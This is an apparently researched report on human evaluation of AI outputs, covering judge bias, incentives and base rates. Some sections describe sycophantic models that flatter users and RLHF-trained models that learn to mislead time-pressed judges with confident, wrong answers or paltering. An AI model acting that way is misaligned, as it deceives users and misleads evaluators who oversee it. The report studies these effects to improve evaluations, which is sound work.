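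Haverals and Martin's experiment with swapped labels gives a rough idea of how much recognizing the author could bias judges who see no labels. Being convinced of who the author was shifted judges' choices by about 7 points in one direction or the other, half of the 13.7-point effect. Suppose that these judges guess the author correctly 60% of the time and trust their guesses as firmly as a label. Correct guesses then outnumber wrong ones by 20 percentage points, so the net effect is 0.2 × 7, or about 1.4 points. That would be negligible if one side wins by 20 points but serious if it wins by two.

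Organizers could have all the answers rewritten in a common style, but this changes what they want to measure and may not hide which model wrote each answer. Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified the original model more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased or translated the answers.

### Answers that agree with the judge

Blinding also doesn't prevent a judge's opinions on the subject from influencing their ratings. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them without good reason. Sharma and colleagues raised the problem for preference ratings in 2023. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarizes their finding that people's preferences can favor answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. Later experiments varied this agreement directly.

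Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In the first, participants read about a dispute in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the community, and rated it from the narrator's point of view. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. In both, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher (0.64 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale), although in the first experiment those replies were the worse advice by the community's standard. People who received sycophantic replies also became surer that they, or the narrator, had been right, and less willing to make amends.

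In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Asking judges which advice was more useful may therefore produce a different winner from asking which assistant they prefer.

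More flattery doesn't always bring better ratings. Naveed and Fain created four versions of one model by giving it different instructions, then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards wrong answers.

| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Respectfulness (1–5) | Satisfaction (1–5) |
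|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 3.66 | 3.76 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | – | 4.41 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 4.47 | – |

The dashes mark averages that the paper's text doesn't give. The fourth version was mildly sycophantic. People rated the objective version significantly lower on both qualities than each of the other three, but they rated the ordinary model about as highly as the sycophantic ones. The ordinary model was already agreeable, siding with the user's stated view in 72 to 80% of test questions. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how readily it agreed, so participants may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement.

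A preference for agreement is especially hard to average out if the model adapts to each user. Suppose voters are evenly split on a question, and agreeing with a voter raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, while disagreeing lowers it to 40%. A model that always takes the same side wins 60% of the time with half the voters and 40% with the other half, which averages to 50%, while a model that works out each voter's opinion and repeats it wins 60% of the time with everyone. On a site where voters write their own prompts, many prompts will reveal the voter's opinion.

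Organizers can reduce the problem by having someone who didn't write the prompt judge the answers. That may not be enough if the judges put themselves in the writer's place, as the readers in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment did. For factual questions, it's safer to have judges check the answer against a source.

### How an expectation can rationally change a verdict

In a human-or-machine test, the most important expectation is the base rate, the share of partners or texts that are machines. A judge's best criterion depends on it, as the example of judge B showed. Let m be the share of machines the judge expects, and let x be the judge's impression of a text on the bell-curve scale used earlier, where human texts center on 0 and machine texts on d′. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a machine wrote the text are

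odds = [m / (1 − m)] × e^(d′x − d′²/2)

The first factor is the judge's expectation. The second is the strength of the evidence, the height of the machine curve at x divided by the height of the human curve. To make as few mistakes as possible, the judge should say "machine" whenever the odds exceed 1, which happens when x is above the threshold

t = d′/2 − ln[m / (1 − m)] / d′

If a judge has a d′ of 1 and m is 50%, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 0.5, so 31% of human texts lie above it. If m rises to 80%, the logarithm is ln 4, or 1.39, so the threshold falls to −0.89 and 81% of human texts lie above it.

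| Share of machines the judge expects | Humans called machines | Machines called machines | Machine passes as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 19% | 81% |
| 50% | 31% | 69% | 31% |
| 80% | 81% | 97% | 3% |

All three judges have the same skill and reason perfectly. If 80% of partners are machines, the judge who expects this is right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the judge who assumes even odds. But if the organizers use equal numbers of humans and machines without telling the judges, the accuracy of the judge who expects 80% machines falls to 58% because that expectation is wrong.

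The pass rate in a two-party test can therefore fall from one year to the next because people have come to expect more bots, even if the machine and the judges' skill stay the same. Stronger evidence makes expectations matter less. With a d′ of 2, judges who expect 50% of their partners to be machines call 16% of humans machines, and judges who expect 80% call 38% of humans machines. A three-party test avoids the problem because every judge knows that exactly one of the two partners is a machine.

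The same reasoning applies to judges who check answers for mistakes. A checker with a d′ of 1 who expects one answer in ten to be wrong, and who considers a missed mistake and a false alarm equally bad, would flag only about 4% of the wrong answers. If missing a mistake is worse, the organizers have to tell the checker so.

### What to tell judges and what to ask them first

In a two-party test, organizers should normally tell every judge the true base rate. A suitable wording is "Before each conversation, the computer chooses a human or a machine at random, with equal chances." The draw should be random each time, because judges who know that exactly five of their ten partners are machines can keep count, and their later verdicts will depend on their earlier ones.

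The only good reason to withhold the base rate is to learn how people would react to a stranger in ordinary life. The judges' own expectations are then part of what the test measures, so organizers need to record them.

When judges rate quality, it's better not to mention AI at all, because knowing that some texts come from machines can change ratings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles, in which an AI label lowered trust only if readers believed the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing. Haverals and Martin kept the word "AI" out of everything their unlabeled group saw. Organizers can explain the concealment afterwards, as Nahar and colleagues did. If judges must know that they are rating models, every system should get the same introduction, without a name, rank or version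 number.

A few questions before the test show what judges bring to it.

| Question | When to ask | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Of your next ten partners, how many do you expect to be machines? | After the instructions | Judges who didn't believe or understand the base rate |
| How good do you expect the answers to be? | Before the first answer | Ratings that reflect disappointment or surprise |
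| Which chatbots do you use, and which is best? | In an earlier session | Judges who may recognize and favor a model |
| What is your own view on this question? | Before the answers appear | A preference for answers that agree |

In Morabito and colleagues' study, how often people used chatbots and how comfortable they were with them did not change how strongly the descriptions affected them. Asking judges how often they use chatbots therefore can't replace asking what they expect.

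The answer to the first question also helps to interpret a judge's criterion c. Suppose a judge with a d′ of 1 expected six of the ten partners to be machines and has a c of −0.5, which is a clear leaning towards "machine". The best criterion for that expectation is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so the expectation accounts for most of the leaning. Both the judge's estimate and this calculation are rough, but the calculation can distinguish a judge who was misinformed from one who tends to say "machine" whatever they expect.

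The questions can change the verdicts, since a judge who has just estimated the number of machines may start looking for them. Organizers can test for this by asking the questions of only a random half of the judges and comparing the two halves' verdicts.

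## Paying and motivating judges

A judge who knows the base rate and sees no labels can still give worthless verdicts, either because they didn't read the texts or because they read every word and couldn't tell the difference. Higher pay may persuade a judge to read the texts, but it won't help if they can't tell the difference.

Accuracy alone doesn't separate the two. Suppose that a judge reads a share e of the items carefully, has a probability s of being right about those, and guesses between two verdicts on the rest. Then

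accuracy = e × s + (1 − e) × 50%

Suppose two judges each pick the better of two outputs, and both are right 60% of the time. The first reads only a quarter of the items, gets 90% of those right, and guesses at random on the rest. The second reads every item. A bonus that got the first judge to read everything would raise their accuracy to 90%, but it would leave the second at 60% because they already read everything.

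### Good-enough answers

Survey researchers have studied half-hearted answers for decades. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes four steps in answering a question well: work out what it means, search memory for what is relevant, combine that into a judgment, and pick the response that fits. People who *satisfice* settle for an answer that is good enough. Some go through all four steps carelessly, while others skip the middle two and pick whatever they could defend if asked.

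Krosnick's theory is that people satisfice, or take shortcuts to an acceptable answer, more when the question is hard, when they are less able to answer it, and when they care less. Someone comparing their twentieth pair of long answers about tax law may meet all three conditions. These shortcuts leave signs in the data, though most of the signs can also have other causes.

| Shortcut | What it looks like | Innocent explanation |
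|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | The left-hand answer wins far more than half the time | Luck, in a short session |
| Straight-lining | The same score for every answer or criterion | The answers are equally good |
| Playing safe | Mostly ties, middle scores or "don't know" | Real uncertainty |
| Agreeing with any statement | "Yes" to both "it is correct" and "it contains errors" | Confusing wording |
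| Not reading | Verdicts faster than anyone can read | One answer is obviously broken |

The first sign is the easiest to interpret. In the literature on questions of this kind, every order effect Krosnick found for options shown on a page or screen favored the early ones. (When people hear the options, the last ones usually benefit, which could matter in tests of voice assistants.) If software places the two answers at random, a careful judge will choose the left one about half the time, whatever their taste. Only about one careful judge in 800 would choose it in 17 or more of 20 pairs.

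Random placement stops this habit from favoring one system, but careless votes still pull the measured win rate towards 50%. If a share k of the votes ignores the content, the measured win rate is (1 − k) × the true win rate + k × 50%. With 30% careless votes, a true win rate of 70% appears as 64%.

### A bonus for checking facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a bonus makes people better at checking a model's facts. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Judges researched each sentence online and decided whether it was accurate. The reference label was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

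In the first round, 475 people from Prolific worked without help, and 75.1% of their verdicts were correct. A majority vote on each sentence raised this to 80.6% according to the paper's main text, or 84.7% according to its appendix. An AI checker that the team had trained to search the web and explain its verdicts was correct 87.7% of the time.

The bonus experiments came later and used harder material. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the AI checker was least confident, which it judged with 60.5% accuracy. All judges received an hourly wage. Those in the bonus groups could earn an extra hour's pay if they gave at least six verdicts and got at least 80% right. Some judges worked alone, while others saw part of the AI checker's output.

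| What judges saw | No bonus | Bonus | No bonus, AI right | No bonus, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 71% | 61% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% | 79% | 64% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Slightly lower | 86% | About 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row.)

The bonus made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three groups, but it may still have helped. For the judges who worked alone, the paper's standard error implies a 95% range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 8.

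The bonus seemed to slow judges down, so they probably tried harder, though this didn't help much. But the rule also gave judges who wanted the money a reason to do fewer sentences. Someone who is right 69% of the time has a 40% chance of getting at least five verdicts out of six right, but only a 14% chance of getting at least 12 out of 14 right, and 14 was about the usual number for an hour.

There is one hint that effort mattered. Judges who worked alone were more accurate with the bonus than without it (67.1% against 61.4%, p = 0.049) on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, which were also harder for people. This is weak evidence, because the p-value is just under 0.05 and many comparisons were made. The overall figures also imply that accuracy on the remaining sentences was about a point lower with the bonus.

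Practice may have improved accuracy more than the bonus did. In a later round without a bonus, when many judges had done the task before, people working alone scored 74.1% on the same hard sentences, up from 67.3%. Some of the improvement could have come from better judges returning more often, but the result still fits the idea that lack of skill was the main limit.

The last column of the table shows over-reliance, which means following an assistant's mistake when you would have done better alone. Judges who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when it was right and worse than a coin toss when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues hoped that the bonus would reduce over-reliance, as higher stakes had in earlier research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but it didn't. On the sentences the AI got wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdicts cut judges' odds of being right to a little under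 half those of unassisted judges, and to a third when both groups had a bonus. A judge who wants to be right may sensibly follow a checker that sounds competent, and a bonus doesn't help the judge tell when the checker is mistaken.

Search results and quotations helped judges when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, so organizers who offer judges an assistant should probably hide its conclusions. In the later round, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and showing judges everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

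Jakesch and colleagues also offered a large bonus, which had no effect. Judges could earn $3 on top of $1.40 by judging at least 9 of 12 self-descriptions correctly. A judge who guesses has a 7% chance of earning the bonus, compared with 20% for a judge who is 58.8% accurate, which was the accuracy of the researchers' own rule. Even if careful reading had raised a judge's accuracy from chance to 58.8%, it would have added only about 40 cents to the judge's expected pay.

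### Attention checks and what they miss

An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it will get right. Oppenheimer et al. (2009) told students, in the text of a questionnaire, to write "I read the instructions" somewhere on the page.

Checks can remove many judges. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, excluded 23 of its 41 crowd workers. The researchers had paid all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 usable examples and were right more often (80.8% against 68.5%), but the student sample was too small for the difference in accuracy to be significant.

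Judgments can still be unstable after careless work is removed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) dropped 151 of 972 preference judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or odd behavior. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

A judge may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined 44 cases in which a judge's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. One judge scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to judges who had no real opinion, and 14 to judges who formed an opinion on the spot and a different one the next time. They report that inconsistency persists among judges who pass attention checks. A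 bonus can't help much with an exchange like the "Hello" one, because it gives even a diligent judge very little to evaluate.

Dropping inconsistent judges can create a new bias. In a second dataset, where judges rated how harmful certain prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more inconsistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower. Removing highly inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as a sign that inconsistency distorts results in one direction. But a judge who gives every prompt 100 without reading it is perfectly consistent and has the highest possible average, so a filter for consistency will keep that judge.

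### Judges who ask a chatbot

Some judges may paste the texts into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The real number is probably higher, since some of the others may not have looked. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using a language model for open-ended questions. (Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of this very survey.)

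The most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. A judge who only clicks A or B leaves no writing style to examine. Attention checks may not help either, because a chatbot reads the whole question and can pass them.

In a human-or-machine test, copied verdicts may raise the judges' accuracy, since good software beat the live judges on the same conversations, and the organizers would then overestimate what people can detect. In a preference test, copied verdicts record a model's output instead of a person's preference. Organizers can warn judges, block copying and pasting, or show the text as an image, but Velutharambath and colleagues point out that such obstacles only make cheating less convenient. Watching judges work in a room is safer, but it makes the sample smaller and more local.

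### Paying by the piece, by the hour or not at all

Paying judges a fixed amount per verdict rewards speed. At 20 cents per comparison, a judge who spends 30 seconds on each earns $24 an hour, and one who spends two minutes earns $6. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that time pressure encourages snap judgments, though they didn't measure its effect. Hourly pay, which Jain and colleagues used, removes the reason to rush but gives judges no financial reason to concentrate.

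Organizers can add a reason by mixing in items with known answers and paying for correct verdicts on those. The judge mustn't be able to recognize them. Let g be the share of known items, b the bonus for each correct one, and c the cost to the judge of reading one item carefully. If careful reading raises accuracy from 50% to s, it pays when

g × b × (s − 50%) > c

Suppose that reading an item carefully takes an extra minute, worth 20 cents to the judge, and that one item in ten has a known correct answer. Suppose also that a judge who guesses is right half the time. If careful reading raises that to 90%, the bonus for each correct answer on a known item must exceed $5 to make the extra minute worthwhile. If careful reading raises it only to 60%, the bonus must exceed $20. A judge who can barely tell the difference between outputs therefore has little financial reason to try, and their low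 skill can be mistaken for laziness.

Visitors to a public leaderboard such as Arena earn nothing by hurrying. They also choose their own prompts, and according to Krosnick, people make more effort on topics that matter to them. But the site reveals the models' names only after a vote, so a curious visitor has a reason to vote before they finish reading. Leaderboards can give less weight to votes from people who seem careless. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that people may also deliberately misreport their preferences to influence a model.

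### Paying for honesty when nobody knows the right answer

Most preferences have no answer key. Organizers could pay judges for agreeing with one another, but then anyone with an unusual opinion has a reason to hide it. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a payment that removes this reason. Each judge gives an answer and also predicts what share of the judges will choose each option. Answers that turn out to be more common than the judges predicted earn a high score. In its simplest form,

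score = ln(x / y) + Σ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

Here x is the share of judges who gave the same answer as this judge, and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share. The second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. It uses pⱼ, this judge's prediction of the share of judges who choose option j, and xⱼ, the actual share. This part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

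Suppose judges compare answers A and B, and all start out thinking it equally likely that 40% or 10% of people prefer A (the numbers are invented). A judge who prefers A has some evidence that this preference is common. By Bayes' rule, that judge now gives the 40% figure a probability of 0.8 and predicts that 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% will choose A. A judge who prefers B gives the 40% figure a probability of 0.4 and predicts 22%.

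If 40% prefer A and everyone is honest, the mean prediction for A is 26.2%, so A is more common than predicted and scores ln(0.40/0.262) = 0.42. B gets 60% of the votes against a prediction of 73% and scores −0.20, so the less popular answer earns more. If only 10% prefer A, the scores are −0.83 for A and 0.16 for B.

Judges don't know which case is real when they answer, so they have to weigh the two by their own probabilities.

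| | Expected score for answering A | Expected score for answering B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who prefers A | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Judge who prefers B | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both judges expect to earn the most by answering honestly. If the organizers paid for agreement instead, the judge who prefers A would expect only 34% of the others to agree, so she would expect to earn more by answering B.

The argument assumes that judges start with the same beliefs, treat their own preference as evidence about other people's, and expect the others to be honest. It also assumes that there are enough judges that one answer hardly affects the averages, but Frank, Cebrian and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with the method were small. Finally, it assumes that judges care only about their average score. A prize for the top tenth breaks this assumption, and Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found in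 *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that, without strong further assumptions, no existing scheme of this family naturally keeps honesty optimal for every payment that rises with the score.

A more basic weakness is that the scheme may not reward judges for reading the answers. If every judge chose the left-hand answer and predicted that everyone else would too, they would all score zero. With the formula above, honest judges also average zero, so as a group they gain nothing by doing the work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that when people are paid by comparison with their peers, they can all end up making no effort. They found that having trusted evaluators check a limited number of items gives stronger incentives. Organizers who can establish even a few reference labels should therefore use them before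 trying more complicated schemes.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a payment scheme for pairwise choices. A judge who prefers A to B gets a bonus if a second judge prefers A to some third answer C, and pays a penalty if another judge prefers B to C. If people like A more than B, A should beat C more often than B does, so an honest judge gains money on average. If everyone answers blindly in the same way, the bonus and the penalty cancel out. The researchers tested the scheme on two existing datasets rather than by paying new judges.

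The truth serum has worked with real raters, though they were not judging model outputs. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social and financial schemes on a task in which online workers classified content. According to Boing Boing's summary, *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), social appeals had no measurable effect, and the truth serum and a fine for disagreeing with other workers clearly did best. Both gave workers a reason to think about how other people would answer, which may have mattered more than the exact formula.

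Recent work on language models has mostly applied the idea to the models themselves. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum to train a model, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores models by how well their answers help to predict other models' answers. No published trial seems to have paid human judges of model outputs this way. A trial would be fairly cheap. Organizers could randomly assign judges to a flat wage, a bonus on known items or the truth serum, and then compare how often each group notices planted errors.

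## How confident, fluent and long answers sway preference ratings

A judge comparing two answers about a drug interaction can see within seconds which one is better organized and sounds more confident, but checking which one is right may take half an hour with a reference book. Even a well-paid judge will be tempted to assess an answer's accuracy by how it reads.

This shortcut works as long as polished answers are more likely to be right. In a hypothetical example, half of all answers are polished. Of those, 80% are right, compared with 30% of the clumsy ones. A judge who accepts every polished answer and rejects every clumsy one gives the correct verdict 75% of the time and accepts 22% of the wrong answers. If a new model polishes every answer but is still right only 55% of the time, the same judge accepts every wrong answer and gives the correct verdict only 55% of the time.

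### Ease of reading and belief

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". The students judged statements true more often when the text was blue or red, which stood out against the white background, than when it was green, yellow or light blue. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, making it more believable by about half a standard deviation.

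In two experiments, Aktepe and Heck found that people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often (summarized in the University of Marburg's *Neue Publikation*, 2025). They combined their results with earlier ones and concluded that the color effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Well-written prose also differs from high-contrast print in many ways, so experiments that change the style of model outputs provide better evidence.

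### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first asked which errors an overall quality score reflects. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models and from the original datasets. Workers recruited through Prolific marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, factual mistakes, refusal of a reasonable request, and inconsistency, meaning misrepresenting information in the request. Other workers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

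A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less effect. The regression can't show whether the people who gave the scores overlooked the factual errors or noticed them and didn't care. (Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they appeared in so few texts that this means little.)

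In a second experiment, the researchers varied the style. Five models, including Llama 2, wrote a total of 1,500 texts, either normally or under one of four hidden instructions: to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words, or to use technical language. Separate groups of judges scored quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each text was. Hosking and colleagues also checked about 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of texts with each error, excluding refusals.

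| Style | Factual errors, judges | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, judges | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Judges marked factual errors in three times as many cautious texts as assertive ones, but the researchers found twice as many in the assertive texts. Even if every mark was correct, the judges would have caught only about 57% of the factual errors in cautious texts and 9% of those in assertive texts. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors they marked.

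The researchers' figures are the weaker part of this comparison. They are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could easily be chance, and the researchers knew what they were testing. So the experiment doesn't establish that assertive texts contain more errors. But the judges marked errors two thirds less often in assertive texts than in cautious ones, and nothing in the researchers' checks suggests that real errors were less common there.

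The judges were generally paying attention. The researchers checked this by including answers that belonged to a different prompt, which judges rated lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But the judges also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. Their poor overall impression had apparently influenced their ratings of separate criteria.

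The judges also worked quickly. They earned £0.60 per pair of texts, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical judge must have spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven or more kinds of error. That left very little time to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, as the instructions told them to do.

### Models trained to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes such mistakes matter more. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers judges will like, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If judges tend to approve confident wrong answers, the language model may learn to write them.

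*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 judges, all experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. All judges earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

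For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on earlier judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests their judges tended to write.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
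|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The three-minute time limit probably matters a great deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 15 minutes, five times the limit. Judges used all of their time, but most can't have read the whole passage, so they had to rely on the model's argument. After training, the model's arguments contained fewer contradictions, and their invented evidence was more convincing.

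The programming judges had a better chance to check the answers, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540), but they still made more mistakes when judging the trained model's programs. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, but only the original model's program failed the judge's first test.

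### A failed replication

In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report serious problems in that paper's code, which they found while trying to build on the work. The training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it had no way to recognize a right answer. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the main thing it could learn was how to sound correct.

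They reran the reading task with the Arena-based reward, using full passages, a newer model and a prompt that let the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the flaws but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the shortened passages don't explain the whole difference from the original result. They reran only one of the three cases and did not use human judges.

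This seriously weakens the evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, though Chandna and colleagues still think the risk is real and say that training on users' feedback has produced misleading models in practice. The evidence about judges is much less affected. People with a few minutes per item accepted far more of the models' wrong answers after the training than before, regardless of why the models came to write as they did. This finding matters more to someone running an evaluation, because the judges will have to assess whatever model a developer submits.

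*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar change in how models write. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the evaluator's top rating. In a marketplace scenario, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These results describe the models' language, not how often judges accept wrong answers.

Hosking and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both used models that are now very old. Newer evidence comes mainly from conversations rather than ratings. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models made people more accurate when arguing for right answers and less accurate when arguing for wrong ones, in both cases by more than human persuaders did.

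Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to discount an unreliable assistant. Participants answered hard two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a reliably right assistant 67% of the time and a reliably wrong one 21% of the time. Those who received no feedback followed the right assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, so they hadn't learned which to trust.

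Most preference ratings resemble the version without feedback, since judges rarely find out which of their verdicts were wrong. Blinding makes it even harder for them to learn which system tends to be wrong, because the systems are unnamed and shuffled.

### Votes for citations

It is doubtful that voters use citations to check claims, although citations ought to help them do so. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web, in a separate section of Chatbot Arena. They then added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model. The win rates in the table are for two equally strong models when one answer has one more unit of the feature. They assume the usual unit, one standard deviation of the difference between answers.

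| Feature | Coefficient (logits) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | 57% |

Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, perhaps because voters noticed some of the contradictions or because there were too few such citations to detect an effect.

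These are correlations, and the results on whether cited pages supported the claims come from only about 800 conversations, with a language model judging the support. An answer with many citations may also come from a more thorough search. One model won 63.9% of its comparisons when it searched widely and 57.6% when it searched less. Voters could have preferred such answers for their content and not minded some irrelevant citations. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to add irrelevant citations to randomly chosen answers without changing the rest of the text.

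### Markers that did not move the judges

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about AI judges, but it includes a human comparison of that kind, with four added markers. The first was a note about popularity, such as a claim that 96% of earlier reviewers had rated the answer highly. The second used academic-looking references to suggest authority, or "citation needed" tags to undermine it. The third described the author's social identity, and the fourth claimed that someone had carefully revised the answer.

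For each marker, three computer science graduate students compared 250 answers with marked copies of the same answers. They rated each copy from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equal quality. Average ratings for overall quality ranged from 2.96 to 2.99 across the four markers, and equivalence tests showed that every average was within 0.30 points of 3. Slight changes in length or tone also made little difference, with average ratings of 2.94 and 2.97 from a panel of six students.

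The averages are more precise than the fairly wide margin of 0.30 suggests. In the experiment on length and tone, ratings varied by about half a point from pair to pair, so an average over 250 pairs has a 95% range of roughly ±0.07. If ratings for the four markers varied by a similar amount, effects much larger than 0.1 points are unlikely among these judges.

However, the format made the markers easy to discount, because judges saw the same answer twice, side by side, and could tell that only a note had changed. Voters comparing two different answers can't isolate a marker so easily. The precision also comes from the number of pairs (250), but the judges were three graduate students, so the results can't show how other kinds of judges would react. Each marker also had a favorable and an unfavorable version, but Xu and colleagues report only one average per marker. If the judges saw both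 versions, opposite effects could have canceled out.

A popularity note probably won't fool an attentive reader who can see that nothing else in the answer has changed. This is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' finding, because their instruction to write assertively affected whole texts and their judges had no cautious version of the same text to compare. Researchers could test how much seeing the original matters by showing some judges only the answers with the note and showing others both versions side by side.

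### When form is part of quality

One objection to much of this evidence is that length, clarity and formatting are part of what makes an answer good. A longer answer may cover a case that the shorter one omits, and numbered steps make assembly instructions easier to follow. Someone reading a condolence letter cares mostly about its tone. Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68 in Hosking and colleagues' data, but this could partly be because good answers sound more assured.

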